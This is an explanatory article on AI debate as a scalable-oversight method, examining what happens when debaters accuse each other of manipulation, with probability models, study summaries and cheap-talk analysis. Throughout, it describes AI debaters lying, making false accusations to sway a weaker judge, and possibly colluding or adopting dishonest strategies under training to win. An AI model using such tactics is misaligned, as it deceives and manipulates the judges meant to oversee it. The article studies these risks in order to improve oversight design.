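# Cry-wolf effects in AI debate: what happens when both debaters accuse each other of manipulation

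## What does it mean for two AI debaters to accuse each other of manipulation?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as an approach to the problem of checking work that the checker could not have produced and perhaps cannot follow unaided, which researchers now call scalable oversight.

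A debater can argue about the question, and it can also warn the judge that its opponent, or one of its opponent's claims, is misleading or manipulative. The warnings are mutual when both debaters do this. If this happens in every debate, the judge may stop paying attention to the warnings. That would be a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were false or because people think they were. Whether this happens in AI debate is an open question, since no published experiment seems to have varied how often debaters accuse each other. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related subjects such as misinformation labels and false alarms.

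### How a debate works

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The debaters can be two copies of one model. Irving and colleagues want them evenly matched because a much stronger debater might tell lies its opponent could not refute.

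In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare every destination in the world. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the same intuition as zooming in on flaws in the opponent's argument until what remains is simple enough for a human to judge.

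AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. If it holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. In their small test, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose them.

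Experiments with language models usually assign the two debaters opposing answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not, and they argued for three rounds about a question on its plot. AI judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. Later results are less uniform. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used ten scientific and technological discoveries, debate helped human judges, but its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

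### Why a debater would warn the judge

One reason for a debater to accuse its opponent of manipulation is that the judge may need the warning. Irving and colleagues worry that a capable system could talk a human into something dangerous. Part of their remedy is that if one debater, Alice, tries this, the other, Bob, can win by pointing it out. They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading statements that the other side exposes. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, add bribery and threats to the tactics a debater might try, and note that these work even if the debater could never carry them out, as long as the judge believes it could.

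The other reason is that warnings may win debates whether or not they are true. In a zero-sum game, anything that lowers the judge's trust in one side raises the other side's chances. Khan and colleagues' instructions to debaters included "demonstrating misleading quotes from your opponent" among the criteria for earning points. In the variant where the judge could ask questions, they also told debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Neither line requires false accusations, but a debater with a weak case has an obvious reason to make one. Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to take gambles, because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one.

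A false accusation can also waste the honest side's limited space. Kovařík and Carey construct a debate in which the dishonest player raises an unlikely problem and the honest player must spend a whole round explaining it away. Their model concerns facts about the world, but a charge of manipulation could plausibly have the same effect, because it takes one sentence to make and perhaps a paragraph to answer.

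Copies of one model will tend to pick up the same habits if each is rewarded for beating the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of reward labels, which are verdicts that developers would use to train a stronger model. If developers rewarded the debaters themselves for winning, and accusations swayed judges without any penalty for the accuser, training would push both debaters to accuse each other.

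Manipulation is also harder to prove than lying. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because a lie doesn't help a debater if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can influence what the judge comes to believe, without losing the debate, by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. An opponent who objected to this would be right but would have trouble showing the judge a false sentence. Kovařík and Carey consider holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but concede that fairness may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question.

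### An invented exchange

Suppose a judge must decide whether Rome or New York lies further north. Rome does, but a judge who knows only the two cities' climates may well think New York does. Before reading the debate, this judge gives Rome a 30% chance. That probability is called the judge's prior.

Debater A argues that Rome is farther north than New York, and debater B argues the opposite. B opens with "New York has snow nearly every winter and Rome hardly ever does. Be careful with A, who is manipulating you." A answers, "B is the one manipulating you. The point about snow is misleading, because snowfall depends on more than latitude. Any atlas puts Rome at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7." B replies that those figures are a trick. A closes with "B has now spoken twice without giving a latitude for either city, so be suspicious of the rest of B's case."

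These warnings differ in what they are about and in whether they give a reason. "Be careful with A" is a general warning because it is about a speaker rather than a particular claim. A's complaint about the snow is a specific warning because it is about one claim, and it gives a reason that the judge could check in an atlas. B's remark that the figures are a trick is also specific, but it gives no reason, so it is a bare warning. A's closing line shows that a general warning can also have a checkable reason, since the judge can reread what B wrote.

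How much a judge can check depends on the rules of the debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. This makes accusations of misquoting easy to settle, but it helps much less with accusations of quoting out of context, because a misleading excerpt can match the story word for word.

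Human debaters produce the same mixture. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates on similar stories between people, many of them from New York University's debate team, and printed some of the transcripts. In one, a debater tells the judge to be "super skeptical of anything B says" because B's first speech quoted nothing in support of B's answer. In another, a debater defending the wrong answer urges the judge to distrust any "definitive" quotation the opponent may offer, as it probably lacks context. This warning appears in an opening statement, which both sides wrote at the same time, so the debater had not yet seen the opponent's quotations.

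Even an accurate warning can point the judge to the wrong answer, because a judge can easily confuse whether a debater has said something false with whether that debater's answer is false. In one debate, about a story called "Stalemate in Space", the debater with the correct answer lied about the plot and the opponent pointed out the lie. Partway through, the judge remarked that both debaters were accusing each other of lying and asked for another round of evidence. The judge's probability for the wrong answer went from 65% to 25%, back up to 67%, and finished at 99%. In another debate, the side with the correct answer put some stolen emeralds on the wrong planet and later admitted having read too quickly. The judge called this a "flat-out lie" and, partly because of it, chose the other answer with 90% confidence. Two transcripts are little evidence of how often this happens, and judges in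 the study they come from were right 84% of the time.

### What the judge might do

The judge in the "Stalemate in Space" debate could ask for more evidence because the rules allowed further rounds. Once a debate is over, a judge who has heard each side accuse the other of manipulation has to decide how to treat the accusations, and there are three reactions to consider.

The judge may ignore the accusations and weigh only the arguments. This does little harm in the invented exchange, since the latitudes settle the question. It would do harm if one debater really were manipulating the judge, because the judge would also ignore the other debater's objection, which Irving and colleagues rely on as a safeguard.

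A second possibility is that the judge distrusts all the arguments, both A's about latitudes and B's about snow. When a warning affects claims it was not meant for, especially true ones, the effect is called spillover. B's "be careful with A" attacked a debater who was telling the truth, but A's accusation could also reduce the judge's trust in A through spillover, by persuading the judge that debaters in general can't be believed.

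Or the judge may decide by the prior, which here means choosing New York. Judges who distrust both debaters often do this because they have little else to go on. But a distrustful judge might instead toss a coin or refuse to decide, and a judge who merely finds the debate tiring might return to their first guess without distrusting either debater.

The damage done when judges return to their priors depends on what those priors were. The stories in the experiments of Michael and colleagues were fictional and unfamiliar, and the probabilities judges had to state before reading any argument were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Returning to the prior would leave these judges close to guessing. In the study by Khan and colleagues, it would erase debate's 28-percentage-point improvement over the question alone, for both AI and human judges. Outside such experiments, judges often begin with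 firm opinions. Irving and colleagues list belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by whether one already accepts the conclusion, among their reasons to worry about debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applies debate to subjective questions, where nobody has a correct answer to check against. One of its simulated judges is a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice, who would have a strong prior to fall back on.

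### Suspicion and discernment

Distrusting everything can look like good judgement, because a reader who rejects more claims will also reject more false ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates distrust from good judgement. It assumes that the reader has some amount of evidence that each claim is false, and rejects the claim when that evidence passes a threshold. There is more evidence against false claims on average, but the amounts for true and false claims overlap.

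Two observed rates are enough to describe such a reader. The hit rate is the share of false claims that the reader rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the reader rejects. (Elsewhere a false alarm is a warning about a claim or speaker that is in fact sound. The false-alarm rate describes what the reader does, whoever gave the warning.) From these come two further quantities, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, defines as follows:

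d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 20% becomes about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart true and false claims lie for this reader, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between true and false claims. A reader with a high criterion needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a claim. Both formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for true and false claims.

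Suppose a reader rejects 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. After a warning, the same reader rejects 75% of false claims and 35% of true ones.

| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After the warning | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |

The warning has made this reader more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Sensitivity has hardly changed, at about 1.1 both times, but the criterion has dropped from 0.29 to −0.14, so the reader now needs less evidence to reject any claim, true or false. Counting only the false claims would therefore make the warning look like a success. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that grades damage to buildings, describes the same pattern, in which a lower criterion raises both hits and false alarms without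 changing the underlying evidence.

Whether the change helps depends on the mix of claims. If half are false, the reader is right 70% of the time both before and after the warning. If nine in ten are true, accuracy falls from 78% to 66%, and if nine in ten are false, it rises from 62% to 74%. An experiment that shows people mostly false claims can therefore make a warning look useful when the warning has only lowered the criterion, so studies of warnings need true items as well as false ones. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), for instance, includes real videos alongside fakes and reports sensitivity separately from bias towards calling a video fake.

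In these experiments people accept or reject claims one by one, but a debate judge has to choose between two answers, so a judge who becomes equally suspicious of both sides could still choose the same winner. In the invented exchange, suspicion would become a problem if the judge's criterion fell far enough for them to reject A's latitudes, the one claim that decides the question. A judge who began at 30% for Rome would then have no reason to change their mind.

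## How often do AI debaters attack each other's honesty?

The worry about mutual warnings assumes that both debaters would make them routinely. Nobody seems to have counted how often AI debaters accuse each other, so the evidence here comes from the debate rules and from studies with other aims. The rules give debaters good reason to accuse each other, but in the limited data from those studies, language models attack their opponents less often than people do.

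### What the judge's instructions reward

Irving and colleagues hope that neither debater will have an incentive to mislead the judge. In their version of the game, debaters don't have to defend an answer they think is false, and both may give the same answer. As a further safeguard, the judge should punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. A debater could therefore win by discrediting its opponent, without showing that its own answer is right.

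They also want one exposed flaw to be enough to win. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any opposing argument unanswered, but an AI debater would only have to refute one. This keeps debates short, because the two sides follow a single disputed point to its end instead of arguing every point. A debater therefore only needs to find one misleading statement in its opponent's case, or persuade the judge that it has found one.

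A false accusation can help a debater with a weak case but hurt one with a strong case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a debater with a 20% chance of winning falsely accuses its opponent of misleading the judge. One time in ten, the judge believes the accusation and awards the accuser the debate. The other nine times, the accusation fails and the debater's chance drops to 15% because it has wasted part of its limited space. Its overall chance is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 23.5%, so the accusation helped. If a debater with an 80% chance makes the same accusation and drops to 75% when it fails, its overall chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 77.5%, so it would have done better to keep to the argument.

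More generally, let w be the chance of winning without the accusation and k the amount by which a failed accusation lowers that chance. Accusing improves a debater's chance of winning if the probability that the judge believes the accusation is greater than k / (1 − w + k). That threshold is about 6% for the weak debater and 20% for the strong one. If failed accusations carry no penalty (k = 0), both debaters should accuse each other in every debate, as long as the judge might believe them.

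The proposal's wording excludes bare accusations, since the judge should punish only what the opponent has revealed to be misleading. But the judge, who knows less about the question than either debater, decides what counts as revealed. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debaters' behaviour will depend critically on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

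They worry that judges may punish too little under the rule. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. They think judges might need explicit instructions to avoid this. If exposing the weaker point doesn't damage the convincing one, Alice also has a reason to broaden her warning and say that, because Bob has misled the judge once, the judge shouldn't trust him about anything else.

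The rule also works poorly for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, because each piece is easy to attack. For these arguments, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This would remove one pretext for calling an opponent misleading, but they say the idea needs testing.

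### Accusations between people and between copies of GPT-4

Michael and colleagues left the rule that judges should punish lying out of their experiments. Their debaters were people who could misread a story, so it was sometimes hard to tell whether one had lied. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. A norm against lying developed anyway, and judges usually decided strongly against a debater whose opponent had caught them in an obvious lie. Accusing an opponent of lying can therefore help a debater even when judges haven't been told to punish liars.

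The study's 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a reliable difference. GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023 but is now several generations old.

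The authors also sorted the judges' mistakes by cause, which helps show how much harm accusations did. In 8% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict (about two of roughly 24), the debater with the correct answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Far more often, in 38% of these debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument. The categories don't include false accusations, though the authors mention that dishonest debaters sometimes convinced a judge that the honest one had lied.

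The paper has no count of accusations, but it prints five human debates chosen at random. Three of them contain an attack on the opponent's honesty or reliability, and in only one did the other side reply in kind. In that debate, about a story called "Cosmic Yo-Yo", one debater told the judge to be "super skeptical" of the other, who then called one of the first debater's statements a lie. The judge asked for evidence that it was a lie, got none, and chose the correct answer with 99% confidence. The mutual accusations did no visible harm here, because one debater had quoted a line from the story that settled the question.

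None of the five randomly chosen debates between copies of GPT-4 contains an attack on the other debater's honesty. In one of them the judge said dishonesty would not be acceptable, but neither debater accused the other of it. Human and GPT-4 debaters differ most clearly in tone on a question the study gave to both, about why a Russian spy sold weapons to some Cubans. One human debater began a reply with "Judge are u serious?" and complained that the opponent had no direct evidence. One of the GPT-4 debaters began with "I respect Debater B's interpretation of the quote". The GPT-4 debaters kept repeating the same quotation until the judge called the debate circular and stopped it.

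Five transcripts are too few to establish a rate. If GPT-4 accused its opponent of dishonesty in 30% of debates, a random sample of five would contain no accusations about one time in six. GPT-4 also engaged little with its opponent in general, which left it few occasions to call the opponent a liar. Judges rated how well it engaged at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people, even though it was given example debates and instructed to take every chance to point out flaws in the other side's argument.

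Khan and colleagues' experiments are also hard to use as evidence of how debaters behave unprompted. Their instructions encouraged debaters to expose misleading quotations, so an accusation of misquoting may only show that the debater was following them. Khan and colleagues don't seem to have published a count of accusations.

### How newer models reply to a personal attack

There is more evidence on what models do once somebody has attacked them. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, collected 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character. They gave the attacks to five language models and compared the models' replies with what the candidates had said. Each model replied once in the role of a generic debater and once in the role of the candidate, with biographical information from Wikipedia.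 (More exactly, it gave five replies to each attack in each role.)

The study sorts replies into three kinds. A rebuttal answers the attack with contrary evidence, an undercutter denies that the attacker's reasons support the conclusion, and a counterattack targets the attacker's character. In the study's example, Donald Trump says that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president. She could rebut this by describing how much she travelled in office, or counterattack by calling him a corrupt liar.

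The human candidates counterattacked 32% of the time. The models averaged 15% as generic debaters and 17% when playing the candidate, but they differed a great deal:

| Model | Counterattacks as a generic debater | Counterattacks as the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 24% | 26% |

Rebuttals made up 59% of the candidates' answers, 67% of the generic debaters' and 76% of those from models playing a candidate.

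Gajewska and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output and, they argue, suppresses even legitimate attacks on character. They also suggest that models are bad at judging when an audience would accept criticism of a person as fair, and report that the counterattacks models did make were often abusive. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm either because it doesn't compare any model before and after safety training. Some models came closer to the human figure than the averages suggest. That figure, 32%, comes from only 97 replies and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro may not differ from the candidates. In both the GPT and the Gemini pairs, the newer model counterattacked more.

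The labels are also open to doubt. A human expert classified the replies along with GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, two of the five models under test. A majority vote with human oversight settled disagreements. Each model agreed with the expert fairly well, scoring just over 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These percentages measure how often a model counterattacks, not how often it would attack first or how often two AI debaters would warn about each other. Voters consider a presidential candidate's character, but a debater's character has no bearing on whether Rome is north of New York. The study also had no judge to reward a counterattack, and it counted all attacks on character, only some of which warn that the opponent is manipulating the audience.

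Even a modest rate of counterattack could make mutual accusations common in a long debate. Suppose one debater attacks the other in each of three rounds, and each attack has an independent 15% chance of drawing a counterattack. At least one counterattack would then occur in 39% of debates, or in 69% at the human rate of 32%. Independence is probably too cautious an assumption, since people tend to escalate. Gajewska and colleagues cite an analysis of social media in which a single personal attack made retaliation more likely and led to long hostile exchanges.

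### Whether training to win would change this

The models in these studies were general-purpose assistants that nobody had trained to win debates. Such training could change their behaviour a great deal. Under the plan that Michael and colleagues propose, an AI judge would learn to imitate human judges' verdicts on many debates. Debaters would then compete against copies of themselves in front of the AI judge and improve by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever earns it reward. Human judges voted heavily against debaters caught in obvious lies, so the AI judge would probably learn to do the same. Debaters would then earn reward for catching their opponent in a lie, and also for making it look as if they had caught one.

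The plan also includes an option to reward debaters after each turn based on the debate's predicted result. An accusation would then earn a reward as soon as it moved the prediction in the accuser's favor, although a good answer from the opponent could reverse the gain a turn later.

Michael and colleagues advise against doing debate training only on models that developers have already made helpful and honest. Such models might never try the dishonest strategies that a more capable system would discover, so honest debaters would get no practice in answering them. Gajewska and colleagues believe that safety training holds back personal attacks. If they are right, following this sensible advice would also remove that restraint, and their figures for ordinary assistants could be well below the rate for trained debaters.

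Training might also reduce accusations. Irving and colleagues hope that it will settle into a state where both debaters are honest, which would leave few lies to expose. They also warn that debaters who no longer meet any lies may forget how to point them out, after which one of them can go back to lying and win for a while. If that happened, true warnings would be rarest just when a judge needed them. Making debaters practise against earlier versions of themselves might help, though they say this doesn't always work.

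No study published by October 2026 seems to have counted accusations before and after training debaters to win. Khan and colleagues found that judges gave more truthful answers when debaters were more persuasive, but this doesn't show whether the more persuasive debaters accused each other more. Michael and colleagues have released data from roughly 150 debates between people and 87 between copies of GPT-4, so a researcher could at least count the accusations in those. The count would have to separate true accusations from false ones, because exposing real lies would also raise the total.

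## What can a judge learn from a warning that both sides give?

How much a judge can learn from a warning depends on how often debaters with the right answer give one and how often debaters with the wrong answer do. A small probability model shows this relationship for an ideal judge, who knows both rates and reasons from them without mistakes. The results are therefore an upper limit on what real judges could learn.

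### A model with two warning rates

Debaters A and B argue for opposing answers, exactly one of which is right. For brevity, we call the debater with the right answer honest and the other dishonest, although a debater with the right answer can also lie. The honest debater warns the judge about its opponent with probability h, and the dishonest debater does so with probability f. For now, we assume that they decide independently whether to warn and that their warnings are bare.

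Suppose only A warns. If A is right, this happens with probability h(1−f), because the honest debater has to warn and the dishonest one has to stay silent. If B is right, it happens with probability f(1−h). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is right than if B is:

h(1−f) / [f(1−h)]

The judge multiplies the odds from before the debate by this ratio to get the new odds. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.3, the ratio is 0.63/0.03, or 21. The judge who gave Rome a 30% chance of being further north than New York started with odds of 3 to 7. If only the debater arguing for Rome warned, the odds would become 9 to 1, a 90% chance.

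B's silence contributes more to the 21 than A's warning does. The warning contributes a factor of h/f = 3, since honest debaters warn three times as often as dishonest ones. This is multiplied by (1−f)/(1−h) = 7 for the silence, which is seven times as common among dishonest debaters.

The probability that both debaters warn is hf whichever answer is right, so the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from the warnings, however far apart h and f are. If f were only 0.1, a lone warning would have a ratio of 81, but a pair of warnings would still have a ratio of 1. A judge can therefore be right to trust warnings in general and still learn nothing from them when both sides warn.

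Now take a judge who starts at 50% and uses nothing but the warnings. As long as h is larger than f, this judge should side with a lone warner and otherwise toss a coin. The judge is then right whenever only the honest debater warns, and half the time when both or neither do:

h(1−f) + ½[hf + (1−h)(1−f)] = 0.5 + (h−f)/2

With h fixed at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| How often the dishonest debater warns (f) | Likelihood ratio of a lone warning | Debates in which both warn | Accuracy from warnings alone |
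|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 27% | 80% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 72% | 55% |
| 90% | 1 | 81% | 50% |

As f rises, lone warnings become rarer and each one is weaker evidence. At an f of 80%, a lone warning for Rome would only take the judge from 30% to 49%, which isn't enough to change the verdict. This is a cry-wolf effect, but the judge isn't making a mistake by responding less to warnings when so many are false.

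The accuracy formula holds even if the debaters' decisions to warn are not independent. Even if both debaters tend to warn on the same topics, lone warnings by the honest debater still outnumber lone warnings by the dishonest one by h−f. The likelihood ratios, however, do depend on independence.

Since false accusations are most useful to debaters with weak cases, f could also be larger than h. If h were 0.5 and f were 0.8, a lone warning would be evidence against the debater who gave it, at odds of 4 to 1.

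### Why the dishonest debater starts to warn

When h is 0.9 and f is 0.3, the dishonest debater lowers its chance of winning whenever it stays silent. If it doesn't warn, it can win only if the honest debater is also silent and it wins the coin toss, which happens 5% of the time. If it does warn, it wins outright when the honest debater is silent and gets a coin toss otherwise, so it wins 55% of the time. Warning adds 50 percentage points whatever h is, because it turns a certain loss into a coin toss when the honest debater warns and a coin toss into a certain win when the honest debater doesn't.

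So if debaters lose nothing by warning and the judge sides with lone warners, f will tend to rise. Since the honest debater gains the same 50 points by warning, h may rise too. Once f passes h, the judge should start to count lone warnings against the warner, and warning no longer helps. The two rates can only settle where they are equal and the judge ignores the warnings. The model doesn't predict how often debaters will end up accusing each other, only that honest and dishonest debaters will do it equally often.

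A judge who doesn't notice that f has risen will trust lone warnings too much. Suppose f is now 90% but the judge still believes it is 30%. After a lone warning, the judge will be about 95% confident in the warner's answer but right only half the time.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. They found that the sender gives only a rough account of the truth, which can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

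Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant whose employer wants able people in a demanding job and less able people in an easier one. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim to be able whether she is or not, and the employer learns nothing. A debater who accuses its opponent of manipulation is like Sally in the second case, because it would like the judge to believe the accusation whether or not it is true.

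Game theorists say such situations settle into an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages have no connection with the truth and the receiver ignores them. According to a lecture on cheap talk by Wolitzky (2024), this is the only kind of equilibrium if the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one.

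Wolitzky describes how a receiver who consults two advisers can make honesty the best choice for each by threatening to do something both would hate if their reports disagree. This doesn't work in a zero-sum debate, where no verdict hurts both sides. Developers could create a shared penalty, such as taking reward from both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, but Kovařík and Carey warn that this would give the debaters a reason to collude by keeping quiet about each other's faults.

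In another result in the lecture, each adviser tells the truth about the parts of a question that its own bias doesn't affect, and the receiver combines the two reports. This result requires the advisers' biases to point along different lines, but two debaters fighting over one verdict have opposite biases along the same line.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) extends this reasoning to everything the debaters write. It proves that if messages carry no penalty and the debaters' interests are directly opposed, the best a judge can guarantee is the error rate they would have had without a debate. The judge can achieve that rate by ignoring the transcript, and the debaters can always prevent anything better by making the transcript unrelated to the truth.

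If this held for real debates, reading one wouldn't help a judge, yet the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were right far more often with a debate than without one. This is probably because they didn't have to take every message on trust, since a program verified the debaters' quotations. The debaters may also have used much weaker strategies than the proof allows. The theorem therefore seems to describe bare warnings well, but not arguments that a judge can check.

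Even for bare warnings, f may stay below h for a long time. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. The model gives the direction of the pressure on debaters but not how fast they would respond.

### Banks that report everything

Warnings can also lose their value when nobody is dishonest. A working paper (Takáts, 2006) and *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) study banks that report suspicious transactions to the government, which investigates based on the reports. When the government prosecutes someone for money laundering, it fines the bank if the bank hadn't reported the transaction, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

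With moderate fines, a bank in the model reports only what looks suspicious. If the fines are too high, it protects itself by reporting everything. As an invented example, suppose one transaction in ten is money laundering and the bank judges transactions correctly 80% of the time. When the bank reports selectively, 31% of reported transactions are laundering, compared with 3% of unreported ones. When it reports everything, 10% of reported transactions are laundering, which is the rate the government already knew.

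The expected number of prosecutions then falls back to what it would be if banks reported nothing. In the model, society is worse off than with no reports, because banks still pay to monitor customers and file the paperwork.

US data up to 2004 fit this account. Fines on banks rose steeply. The number of suspicious-activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But American law enforcement changed in many other ways after the September 2001 attacks, and the number of prosecutions only indirectly measures how informative the reports were.

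*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, but the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. So pressure to report more doesn't always produce crying wolf, and may sometimes bring out useful warnings.

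Unlike banks, debaters accuse a rival and can win by doing so, but their incentives could become lopsided in the same way. If developers penalised a debater for missing its opponent's manipulation but never for a false alarm, even a well-meaning debater would do best to warn every time. Both h and f would then be 100%, and the judge would learn nothing from a warning.

Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. A similar penalty would also change debaters' incentives, particularly if it applied only to false warnings. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) explains why a receiver can always ignore one of two senders when false reports carry no penalty, but not when they do. An ignored sender gains nothing from a penalized false report, so it tells the truth, and then the receiver ought to listen. In the two-rate model, though, a lone warning gains the dishonest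 debater 50 percentage points whenever the judge believes it, so a small penalty wouldn't deter it.

### When one debater answers the other

So far the debaters have decided independently whether to warn. This fairly describes opening statements that both sides write at the same time, but later in a debate, a warning is often a reply to an earlier one.

Warnings from both sides don't always cancel out. Suppose A speaks first, warning 90% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, and B always responds with a warning of its own. B's warning gives the judge no evidence, because B would have given it in any case. A's warning is three times as likely if A is right as if A is wrong, so a judge who began with even odds should give A a 75% chance of being right.

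A judge who treats mutual warnings as a draw will lose accuracy. If B warns at the usual rates when A has stayed silent, that judge is right 65% of the time, while a judge who gives the opening accusation its proper weight is right 80% of the time.

Retaliation might be informative if debaters respond differently to fair and unfair accusations. If a wrongly accused debater retaliated 90% of the time and a fairly accused one 60%, the ratio in A's favour would drop from 3 to 2. An advantage for whoever accuses first also gives dishonest debaters a reason to accuse first. If they did so 80% of the time, the ratio would be barely above 1 even if the other debater always retaliated.

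A lone warning is weaker evidence when it comes in the final turn. Most of its value came from the other side's silence, which is uninformative if the other side had no chance to warn, so A's warning would have a ratio of 3 instead of 21. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater who knows the opponent can't respond can get away with bolder claims. They propose choosing the order at random or having both sides speak simultaneously. They also suggest checking how much the result depends on who speaks last, since a strong dependence means the debate is probably not tracking the truth. They add that some debates may favour the first speaker instead, because the judge anchors on what they hear first.

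Warnings from both sides can also favour one debater if the two have different habits. For example, A and B might be different models that both warn 90% of the time when they are right. When they are wrong, A warns 80% of the time and B only 30%. If both warn, the judge should give B a 73% chance of being right, because B's warnings are more reliable. This clue would disappear if the debaters were copies of one model.

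### Warnings that come with a reason

Either debater can write "my opponent is manipulating you" whether or not it is true, but only a debater whose opponent has misquoted a story can point to the line that shows it. Wolitzky makes the same distinction between cheap talk, where the available messages don't depend on the facts, and verifiable information, where they do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as opposite ends of a range, from speakers who can lie freely to speakers who can withhold information but can't lie.

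*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) builds a model of debate around this difference. The truth determines which moves each debater can make, and the designer chooses a rule for picking the winner. In the paper's example, a politician who knows little about minimum wages consults two economists who know the history of every increase. By setting up the right game, the politician can find out roughly how many supporting examples each economist had to choose from. An economist with few examples can't make up for it by sounding more certain.

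In the two-rate model, it helps to give a warning and its reason separate likelihood ratios. Suppose both debaters warn in every debate, so that the warnings have a ratio of 1, and both always give a reason. The honest debater's reason survives checking 80% of the time and the dishonest debater's 20% of the time. These rates are invented, and they assume that whether one reason survives doesn't affect the other's chances. If the judge checks both reasons and only A's survives, the ratio for the reasons is (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2), or 16 in favour of A being the honest debater, and the warnings add nothing to it.

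A sound reason does not always favour the right answer, as the "Stalemate in Space" debate showed. If honest and dishonest debaters made exposable errors equally often, reasons that survived checking would also have a ratio of 1 as evidence about who was right. The judge would still learn from them which statements to disregard.

A warning can also be useful by showing the judge where to look, even if its likelihood ratio is 1. This matters when checking takes time. In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, the judge can verify only one claim per debate. If each debater demands that the judge check something different, a judge who picks at random will miss the more important claim half the time. Accusations can also crowd evidence out of the debate, and even an ideal judge can't recover it.

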